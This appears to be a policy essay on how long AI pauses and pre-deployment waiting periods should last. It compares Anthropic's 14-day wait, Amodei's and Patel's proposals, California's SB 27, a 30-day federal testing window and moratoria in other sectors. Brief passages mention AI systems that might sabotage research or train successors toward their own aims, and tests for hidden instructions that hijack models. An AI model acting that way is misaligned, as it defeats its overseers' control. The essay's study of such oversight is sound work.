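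Metzinger's proposed ban would have lasted until 2050, 29 years from publication. He wanted researchers to use the time to work out which kinds of artificial experience, if any, would be acceptable, and to replace the general ban with more precise limits as they learned. He said governments might lift the ban earlier or extend it. The date was therefore provisional, and he did not derive it from how long the research would take, so 2045 or 2055 would fit his argument just as well.

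A bigger problem is deciding what the ban covers. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness, so they can't say which AI research risks creating it. The word "knowingly" makes this worse, because a company that never investigates whether its models might be conscious could claim that it took no known risk, while one that looks carefully might have to stop. Metzinger could answer that the research is meant to clear up this uncertainty, and that a cautious ban is better than discovering the suffering afterwards. But governments would need some test from the first day, such as a list of prohibited designs, for a date in 2050 to have much effect.

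Preventing an AI takeover and protecting AI from suffering could also require pauses of different lengths. Researchers might learn to control advanced AI by 2035 and still not know whether it feels anything. A pause that ended once AI was safe for people would then end too early for Metzinger's purpose.

### Numbers based on a lead, on the work or on a signal

| Proposal | Length | Main basis | What could justify a different length |
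|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | At least 6 weeks | Developer's lead | A longer or shorter lead; tests of the new security |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | 2 to 9 months | Developer's lead | A longer or shorter lead |
| Six-month letter | At least 6 months | Signal | A different view of what people would sign |
| Amodei's slowdown | 1 to 2 years | Estimate of safety work | Faster or slower progress in alignment |
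| AI 2040 | About 10 years | Estimate of safety work | A change in the research programme |
| Yudkowsky's halt | Indefinite, perhaps 30 years or more | Estimate of safety work | Evidence that safety can be tested without disaster |
| Metzinger's ban | Until 2050 | Signal, with later revision | An agreed theory of consciousness |

The pause lengths based on a developer's lead are all under a year, and those based on the safety work are all a year or more. If both are roughly right, no company can pause for long enough on its own, whether it waits six weeks or ten. Governments could lengthen the lead by protecting model weights from theft, or reduce the need for one by getting rivals to pause at the same time. Anthropic's delay may help lengthen the lead if it makes the weights harder to steal.

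A company's own pause can still reduce the risk. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause was too short to keep the danger under the ceiling, but it more than halved the chance of catastrophe. How much a pause helps depends heavily on what the company stops. Stopping all research on more capable models for six weeks would hold back progress many times as much as going six weeks without a new pretraining run.

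## Choosing a waiting period before a new AI model is used or released

A waiting period begins after a model has been trained, unlike Anthropic's six-week delay, which postponed training. During this period, the company may test the new model but may not use it to help build the next one, and its researchers keep using the previous model.

Amodei proposed a waiting period because AI companies use their models to improve the next ones. For years this meant routine tasks, such as writing code to filter data. He thinks models may soon be able to build their own successors, which would build theirs, without any human involvement or understanding. A waiting period sets a minimum time between rounds of this process. Gould and Bostock quote his comparison of it to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running out of control.

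A wait before public release protects the public from an untested model, but the company can use the model in its own research during the wait. A wait before internal use lets the company sell the model at once, so customers may have it before the company's own researchers do. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this as an advantage, because society can respond to a model before the company uses it to speed up research.

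In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that no model may help build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. He argues that safeguards too weak for public release are also too weak for the more dangerous job of building a stronger AI. The full wait would be longer than 90 days because the company would first have to prepare the model for release.

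### Proposals from ten days to nine months

| Proposal | Length | What starts the clock | What the model may not do until it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| annawang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Filing a fingerprint of the model with an auditor | Anything inside the company except safety testing |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | The end of training | Help research on more capable models |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | The end of training | Help make future frontier models more capable |
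| Patel | At least 90 days | Public release | Help build its successor |
| AI Futures Project | Perhaps 9 months | The end of training | Conduct or assist AI research |
| California's SB 27 | Blank | The last change to the model's weights | Automate or improve frontier AI research |

Amodei would let a government agency substantially lengthen the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic calls its own 14-day period an experiment and a "first small step". The passages that introduce these numbers give no reason for them.

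The AI Futures Project proposes a wait of nine months, which it calls its best guess. Its staff worked out this and their other proposals in about a week. They want a long wait to delay the point at which AI systems can sabotage research or train the next model to serve their own aims, but that reason would support eight or twelve months equally well.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) bases the waiting period on how long problems take to find, which testers could measure. It suggests starting at ten days and lengthening the wait as models improve, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. These include problems that appear when many copies work together, when a model works on a long task or when it builds up memories. If a model can work on one project for a month, ten days of testing can't show how it behaves in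 the fourth week.

Under this plan, the developer sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so that the auditor can later check that the model in use is the one that completed the waiting period. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and each would have its own waiting period. After the first ten days, a company that filed a new version every day would also have one finishing its waiting period every day, so its research would continue without interruption but always use a model at least ten days old.

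annawang considered stopping further training during the wait as well, but rejected the idea for two reasons. Developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and they would store up better methods for later. The plan also has an emergency exception. If a harmful model is already causing damage, the auditor may allow early use of one named version to respond to it.

The drafter also has to define what counts as a new model. Amodei's waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. To prevent this, annawang proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its waiting period, so that ten small improvements would together count as one large one.

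Most of the proposals restrict only the use of a model for AI research, so an auditor would have to look at what the model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this. A ban on all internal use except safety testing is easier to check, but the company loses the model's help with harmless work such as accounting.

### How the delay builds up from one model to the next

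A two-month wait before each new model is used can delay later models by more than two months, although each model adds less than two months to the total delay. This could happen if, for example, each model takes six months of work to build at today's speed and doubles the speed of research once researchers are allowed to use it.

| Model | Finished with no wait | Finished with a two-month wait | Delay |
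|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |
| Second | Month 9 | Month 10 | 1 month |
| Third | Month 10.5 | Month 12.5 | 2 months |
| Fourth | Month 11.25 | Month 14 | 2.75 months |

The first model is finished in month 6. Without a wait, it immediately doubles the speed of research, and the second model takes three months. With the wait, researchers work for two months at the old speed and then two at the new one, so the second model takes four months. They lose one month instead of two because they keep working during the wait. The same thing happens with the third model, which is already a month behind when work on it starts.

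The effect depends on how much each model speeds up research. If each one made research only 10% faster, the second model would be less than six days late. A waiting period therefore slows AI development only slightly while AI contributes little to research, but slows it much more during a *takeoff*, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this, because people who doubt that a takeoff is coming should expect the rule to have little effect and so may not oppose it.

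### What the forecasts assume

Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delays. Lifland reports the project's own median estimates for the first two milestones below, and Gould and Bostock estimate the third.

| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks later | About 2 months later |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |
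| Superintelligence | 37 days later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Later milestones have longer delays, as in the simple example. The two sets of estimates are consistent, but this is weak evidence that either is right because both come from the same model.

Lifland calls the assumptions behind the 60- to 90-day estimates generous. They assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. A law is unlikely to be in force by then, and Amodei's version would cover only significant advances. The 14-day estimates assume that the rule stays in place throughout the takeoff, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

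Gould and Bostock's figures also suggest that longer waits bring diminishing returns. A 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days for each day of waiting, but each further day up to 60 adds only about 1.9 days. Amodei wanted an "extra year or two". Gaining one year would take a wait of about six months if each day beyond the 60th also added 1.9 days, and longer if returns kept falling.

The date of the takeoff is much less certain than these figures suggest. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one main assumption in a model derived from the AI Futures Project's. In the original, AI's judgement about research improves equally fast in every respect. In the new version, AI improves much more slowly at judging whether good test results will turn into real-world value, which is hard to measure. This change moves the forecast date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June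 2027 to February 2029.

That is a difference of 20 months, four times the longest delay forecast for a 90-day wait. The forecasts are therefore more useful for comparing waiting periods than for predicting how much time a wait would provide. They can show that a 14-day wait would provide far less time than a 60-day wait, even if both estimates are wrong by a factor of two.

### What testers can do in 14, 30 or 90 days

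A regulator who mainly wants time for testing needs to estimate how long it takes to run the tests and act on the results, but doesn't need to forecast the takeoff. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects testers' own accounts of how long they spent testing OpenAI's models. The table also includes a review by METR that covered several companies.

| What the testers examined | Time spent |
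|---|---|
| GPT-5, by METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, for hidden instructions that hijack a model | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5, by the biosecurity group SecureBio | 8 days |
| Internal models at four companies, by METR | 4 weeks |

METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the model's release. A 14-day wait from 10 July would have ended more than a week before those results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported preliminary findings ten days after receiving the first version. Fourteen days may therefore be enough for a specialised test, or for repeating familiar tests on an improved model, but it is short for a broad evaluation of a new model.

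Thirty days would be long enough for an evaluation like the one of GPT-5. It would also roughly match the assessment window in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That study is the closest to the kind of evaluation needed during a waiting period, because it looked for misaligned behaviour in the companies' most capable internal models, including in their unedited reasoning.

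No tester in these accounts had 90 days. A 90-day wait could fit three weeks of tests, several weeks of repairs and three weeks of retesting. It would also give testers time to watch a model do a month-long task. But under a rule that counts from the last change to the weights, repairs would restart the wait, so a company might leave a moderate problem unfixed. A shorter second wait for repaired models would reduce that temptation.

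These accounts show how long testers worked, which may be less time than they needed because, like drug reviewers, they had to fit their work to a deadline. METR described one evaluation as taking "only three weeks". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little time, access and information, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

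More time would not make up for poor access. A tester who can only send questions to a model may learn less in 90 days than one who can read its reasoning learns in 30. Companies can also start testing before the waiting period begins by giving evaluators early versions during training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. That could shorten the wait if the final version is similar enough for the early results to apply.

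Anthropic's pledge lets the company use the model for capabilities research from day 15, whatever the test results. A law could require the developer to publish its test results before the wait ends, or let an auditor extend the wait if tests reveal a serious problem.

### How 90 days of government access became 30

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining AI models before their release. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", who would get early access to help secure critical infrastructure.

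Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the order in May, saying it could get in the way of America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the draft, which allowed up to 90 days. Sources quoted by KRDO said AI companies involved in the talks preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, secured the shorter 30-day period.

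The section on frontier models is almost the same in both versions, apart from the change from 90 days to 30, which is unusually good evidence of a bargain over the number itself. Some news reports made the change sound larger. The draft was already voluntary and contained the same sentence ruling out mandatory licensing, but The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* describes the 90 days as "mandated".

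The 90-day review also drew a practical objection. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that people in the talks did not know whether a company could share its model with allied governments for their own safety tests during the review. If allies had to wait until the review ended, a long American review would either delay the release or leave them no time to test. Letting several governments test at once would solve this better than shortening the review.

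Thirty days is close to the four weeks of access that METR had before the release of GPT-5, so it is workable for one broad evaluation. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The period also ends when the model is released to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days.

Outsiders can't yet judge how the government uses the time. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. He calls the result a de facto licensing system. If he is right, the officially voluntary 30-day period may be less voluntary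 in practice.

### California's bill with a blank for the length

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. It would require a waiting period from 1 April 2027 but leaves the length blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project. In *Analyzing SB 27*, they support the bill but describe its weaknesses in detail.

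During the wait, a developer could keep training the model, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to significantly improve how it designs or trains frontier models. The rule would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year.

The bill would also limit the share of computing power that these companies may spend on such research, but it leaves that number blank too. The limit slows research immediately, while the wait has more effect once AI does most of the research. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so.

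Lifland and colleagues' main worry about the wait is that companies could avoid it by using smaller models. The bill covers only models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. As training methods improve, a new model below that limit can outperform an older, larger one. If the wait is several months, they think this is probably already true, so a company could do its research with a new small model instead of an old large one.

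This loophole would also make a longer wait less useful, because adding another month changes almost nothing once the best exempt model is better than the best model that has finished waiting. Legislators should therefore close the loophole before they debate the length of the wait. They could define covered models by capability, as annawang does, though capability is harder to measure than computing power.

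A company might also get around the rule through its customers. A start-up could buy access to a new model on the first day, use it for AI research and pass the results back to the developer. Patel suggests that publicly released models might refuse to do advanced AI research during the wait. He wants this mainly to keep foreign rivals from using them for this research, but it would also make the customer workaround harder.

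Companies would have to report how they use their computing power, but independent checks of these reports would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the limits take effect. Lifland and colleagues mostly expect AI to be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. If they are right, the most important part of the takeoff could be over before the checks begin.

Legislators will have to fill in the length of the waiting period, which should depend on what they want it to achieve. About 30 days would give testers time for one broad evaluation. Slowing the takeoff substantially would require a wait of several months, and probably the limit on computing power as well. A compromise between the two lengths may be longer than the tests require and still too short to slow the takeoff much.

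### Whether one company should wait alone

Some critics find Anthropic's 14 days absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that after six more generations of models, Anthropic will no longer be able to stop AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days.

He deliberately makes this estimate generous by assuming that research stops completely during each wait. Gould and Bostock allow for research with the previous model, and their figure of 37 days is less than half of his. Häggström's real objection is that Anthropic has other choices, including giving up the attempt to build something that might kill everyone. A longer waiting period would not answer that objection, because he wants the company to stop.

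Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic hasn't committed to doing so on its own. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei's position makes more sense if the rivals are more reckless, because waiting could increase the danger if it lets them take the lead.

The forecasts give a rough estimate of the delay that waiting alone would cause. If they applied to a single company, a 14-day wait would make it reach superintelligence 37 days later than it otherwise would, and a 60-day wait 126 days later. A company only a few months ahead of its rivals could probably stay ahead with the 14-day wait but might lose its whole lead with the 60-day one. Anthropic has not given this as its reason for choosing 14 days.

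Losing customers is a smaller problem, at least at first. Fortune (2026) notes that companies which slow down too much risk losing customers to a rival with a more capable model. But a company can still sell its newest model during a wait before internal use, so customers would notice only when later models arrived late. A wait before public release would reduce its sales immediately.

A shared rule would remove most of this disadvantage. Fortune reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. Patel expects the leading company to have less and less reason to release its best models as AI speeds up research, because preparing a release takes effort that could go into building the next model. This would make that company the least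 likely to adopt his 90-day rule voluntarily.

Anthropic's experiment could still help others decide how long to wait. The company could keep testing each model after day 14 and publish the date on which its testers found each serious problem. If they found nearly all of them in the first two weeks, testing would give little reason to wait longer. If they found many in the second month, legislators would have evidence for a waiting period of 60 days or more.

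## Judging an AI time limit against those of other sectors

Legislators who have to fill in a blank like the one in California's bill will hear many suggestions. Five questions help to judge any proposed length, in AI or elsewhere:

- What work is the time for?
- Who has estimated how long that work takes, and did they do so before the number became public?
- How far will the technology move in the meantime?
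- What happens at the end if nobody acts?
- Who would gain from an extension, and could they get one?

A time limit based on neither a specific task nor an estimate of the time needed is only a convention. Relying on convention is riskier for a one-off moratorium than for a routine deadline, such as the 90 days software vendors are often given to fix a flaw before it is disclosed. Whether a limit ends on time depends more on what happens if no one acts, and on who gains from delay, than on how carefully its length was chosen.

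### Eleven limits compared

| Limit | Length set | Basis of the length | Default at expiry | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing a human embryo in a UK laboratory | 14 days | A visible event at about day 15, and easy counting | The experiment must stop | Unchanged since 1990 |
| Stop on H5N1 transmission research | 60 days | A task, without an estimate | Research may resume | 12 months |
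| US review of a standard novel drug | 10 months, starting 60 days after filing | Bargain | The drug stays off the market | Nearly always on time in 2025 |
| Ban on new US internet taxes | 3 years | Bargain, with time for a commission | States may tax | 17 years, then permanent |
| Swiss moratorium on modified crops | 5 years | Set before officials planned the research | Growing may begin | 25 years, if it ends in 2030 |
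| Moratorium on commercial whaling | None; review by 1990 | Time for a scientific assessment | The zero limits stay | About 40 years so far |
| Arctic high-seas fishing | 16 years | Bargain | Renews for 5 years unless a party objects | Due to run until 2037 |
| Postponement of EU rules for stand-alone high-risk AI | 16 months | The Commission's long-stop date | The rules apply | Due to end in December 2027 |
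| Pause on training beyond GPT-4 | At least 6 months | Signal | Training may resume | Never began |
| Freeze on state AI laws | 10 years | Mistaken precedent or room for bargaining | States may enforce their laws | Never enacted |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for research | 14 days | None given | The use may begin | Experiment announced in November 2026 |

The flu, internet tax and Swiss limits each lasted at least five times as long as their sponsors first announced. In all three cases people were waiting for an agreement, and waiting did little to produce one. The FDA mostly meets its drug deadline because it depends on the companies' fees.

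These cases are well known, and limits that ended on time attract less attention, so a fivefold overrun could happen again but shouldn't be taken as a prediction. None of the four AI limits has run its full term, so for now the evidence on how such limits end has to come from other sectors.

### How far AI moves in 14 days, six months and ten years

The same number of months covers more technical change in AI than it did a few years ago. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026).

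A stricter count includes only models that set a record. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index of general capability. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models that reason step by step before answering set records on this index, one every 53 days on average. The index rose 14 points a year in that period, compared with 6 points a year for earlier types of model.

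Counting only new base models, the product of pretraining, gives the longest interval. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) infers from public information that OpenAI's latest base model came five to six months after its previous one.

| What to count | Recent pace | In 14 days | In six months | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major releases by OpenAI and Anthropic | One every 18 days | 0.8 | 10 | About 200 |
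| Record-setting models | One every 53 days | 0.3 | 3.4 | About 70 |
| New OpenAI base models | One every 5 to 6 months | 0.1 | 1 | 20 to 24 |
| Points on Epoch AI's index | 14 a year | 0.5 | 7 | 140 |

When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in March 2023, six months was long enough for two or three major releases and a rise of about three points on the index. In 2026 the index rises by three points in 11 weeks.

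At the present rate, scores would rise by 140 points in ten years, almost four times the gap between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Nobody knows what such a score would mean, so a ten-year limit on AI can't be based on a forecast of the technology when the limit ends.

Ten years is a more ordinary length in slower fields such as drug development and seabed mining, where a ten-year moratorium would last no longer than one development cycle. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to approval. The International Seabed Authority's exploration contracts last 15 years, and mining can begin only after a further application.

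The FDA's review of a standard novel drug takes about 12 months from filing, or 7% to 10% of the drug's development time. Anthropic's 14 days is a similar share of the time between base models, but a quarter of the time between records and nearly four fifths of the time between releases. By the standards of drug review, 14 days is normal or very long, depending on what counts as a new product.

### Why such ratios can mislead

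The number of releases and records depends partly on how companies divide their work into products. A company that splits one launch into three models raises the number of releases without making more progress. GPT-5 Pro counts as a record because it beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, although the margin of error for one model is often about three points either way.

Measures of the speed of AI progress disagree even more. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, use figures that OpenAI published in November on its base models' pretraining loss, which is their error in predicting unseen text, in this case the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. On that measure, 14 days in late 2026 bring as much progress as 14 weeks did before.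 On Epoch AI's index, 14 days bring as much as about 33 days did under the old trend. Progress has not sped up on one of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, a set of programming tasks with five attempts and no outside tools.

The sevenfold figure may also describe a temporary burst. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The data fit this account fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. He doubts a suspicion that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

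A similar dispute concerns the speed of Anthropic's progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that METR found the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's own contribution is probably the main reason the pace is still so high. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began that year and is still running, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same methods a year later, in which case its progress need not double in speed again.

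Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, accept METR's finding and calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. This disagreement hardly matters for a 14-day limit, but it matters a great deal for a limit of several years, because a self-reinforcing speed-up could concentrate most of the change in the first year.

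A count of model generations also leaves out how long the work takes. A tester who wants to watch a model do a month-long task needs a month, however many models companies release in the meantime. Faster releases don't speed up a public consultation either. AI can speed up research, and Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's staff may now work ten times as fast with its help. But experiments also need computing power, so in her simple model ten times the labour produces only about three times the results. If the same held for safety research, six weeks of work with AI would produce as much as about 19 weeks without it. That could justify shortening a pause meant for research, but not one meant for writing laws.

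### Limits written in units of progress

If days are a poor unit, a drafter could use technical progress instead. Pachocki of OpenAI did this when he proposed common limits on loss, which companies would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. This end condition would adjust by itself if progress sped up.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. He values loss as a research tool but warns that it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to work harder on that stage. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but very different capability scores, 127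 and 149.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each divides text into units differently and trains on different data. Broader tests have problems too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR and found that the skills useful in AI research have become harder to measure as they have improved.

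A cruder solution is to keep the calendar date and add an early review if the pace changes. Anthropic's safety policy already contains a suitable trigger: progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research. A law could let an outside evaluator such as METR decide when a developer has reached that threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed it, while the company said only that it "may imminently" do so. This disagreement shows why the decision shouldn't be left to the developer.

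### Whether past restraint is a guide to AI

All these comparisons assume that people can hold back AI as they have held back other technologies. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that states and scientists have turned away from promising technologies more often than most people think. Abandoned projects are much less visible than successful ones, so it is easy to conclude that people always build whatever they can.

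Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Her examples of technologies that people slowed or avoided despite their value include human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She also questions whether anybody should want to win an AI race, since a developer who believes that the technology could kill everyone has a selfish reason to slow down.

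Critics answer that AI is under much stronger commercial pressure. There was little demand for human cloning, whereas AI companies can sell each new model immediately. Amodei grants that competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he thinks it can also spread good habits. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This pressure seems more likely to spread practices that are easy to adopt than to spread long delays.

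Another difference is that AI has many developers, whereas the scientists who met at Asilomar could speak for much of their field. Ten Chinese companies released at least 28 major models between January and September 2026, twice as many as OpenAI and Anthropic. But three companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, made all 13 of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data, so an agreement among them could slow the frontier for a while. Other developers would probably soon catch up if those three stopped advancing. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached a level in July 2026 that the best American model had passed only four months earlier.

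Verification may be the hardest problem. Inspectors can look for a whaling ship or check an embryo's date of fertilisation, but better training methods exist mostly as code and ideas, which are harder to inspect. Even evaluators given access by a company may be unable to share what they learn. For example, METR's published report on Anthropic omits most of the evidence its researchers found most informative.

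Maas and Grace argue persuasively that restraint is possible, even for valuable technologies. Their cases help much less with choosing a length, since many of these technologies were held back by rules, costs or public distaste with no end date. The critics' points about verification and the number of developers are more relevant to length, because they help in estimating how soon a rival could make a pause pointless.

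### Anthropic's 14 days

The stated purpose of the 14-day wait is to be a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. But Anthropic named no task that takes 14 days, and the public estimates of the wait's effect came from outsiders after the announcement. Lifland thinks the wait is valuable partly as practice in using such a rule.

AI models will improve very little during a 14-day wait. The best public models gain about half a point on Epoch AI's index in that time. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), METR's graph of Anthropic's models shows a rise of 29 points a year, or about 1.1 points in 14 days. Both gains are smaller than the margin of error for a single model. In the same graph, early and later versions of what seem to be the same models differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress, so the choice of which version starts the waiting period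 could matter more than the wait itself.

It is also unclear which models the wait covers. According to the wording Häggström quotes, it applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". If this meant the public frontier of the whole industry, the wait would have covered only one Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, in the 21 months of Epoch AI's records. Anthropic may well mean its own frontier, but it should make that explicit.

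When the time limit expires, research use may begin regardless of the test results. People who fear a takeoff would benefit from an extension, but only Anthropic can grant one, and it would be at a disadvantage while its rivals carried on. An extension is therefore unlikely without a law or an agreement.

Fourteen days is a reasonable length for a rehearsal. The company can find out whether its staff can keep a new model out of their research, and it loses little if the rule needs changes. The danger is that 14 days could become a precedent that a legislator copies into law, even though nobody chose the number for that purpose.

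### Ten years without state AI laws

The freeze the House passed in 2025 does worse on nearly every question. Its supporters wanted time for legislators to learn and for Congress to write a national law, but the bill did not assign either task to anyone, and no sponsor published an estimate of the time needed.

At the 2026 rate, companies could release some 200 major models in ten years. That assumes a steady pace, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. If they are right, the freeze would have covered the whole transition, and it probably would have even if they are off by several years.

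The states would have regained their powers automatically in 2035, but the internet tax ban suggests that such a freeze is hard to end. AI companies would have gained from an extension, and by then they would have spent a decade building products and signing contracts that relied on the absence of state rules.

A two-year freeze with a report due after 18 months would have been easier to defend, because to extend it Congress would have had to explain, with evidence from those two years, why the states should wait any longer. Two years is still a long time in AI. At the recent rate, the index would rise by 28 points in that time, about the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.
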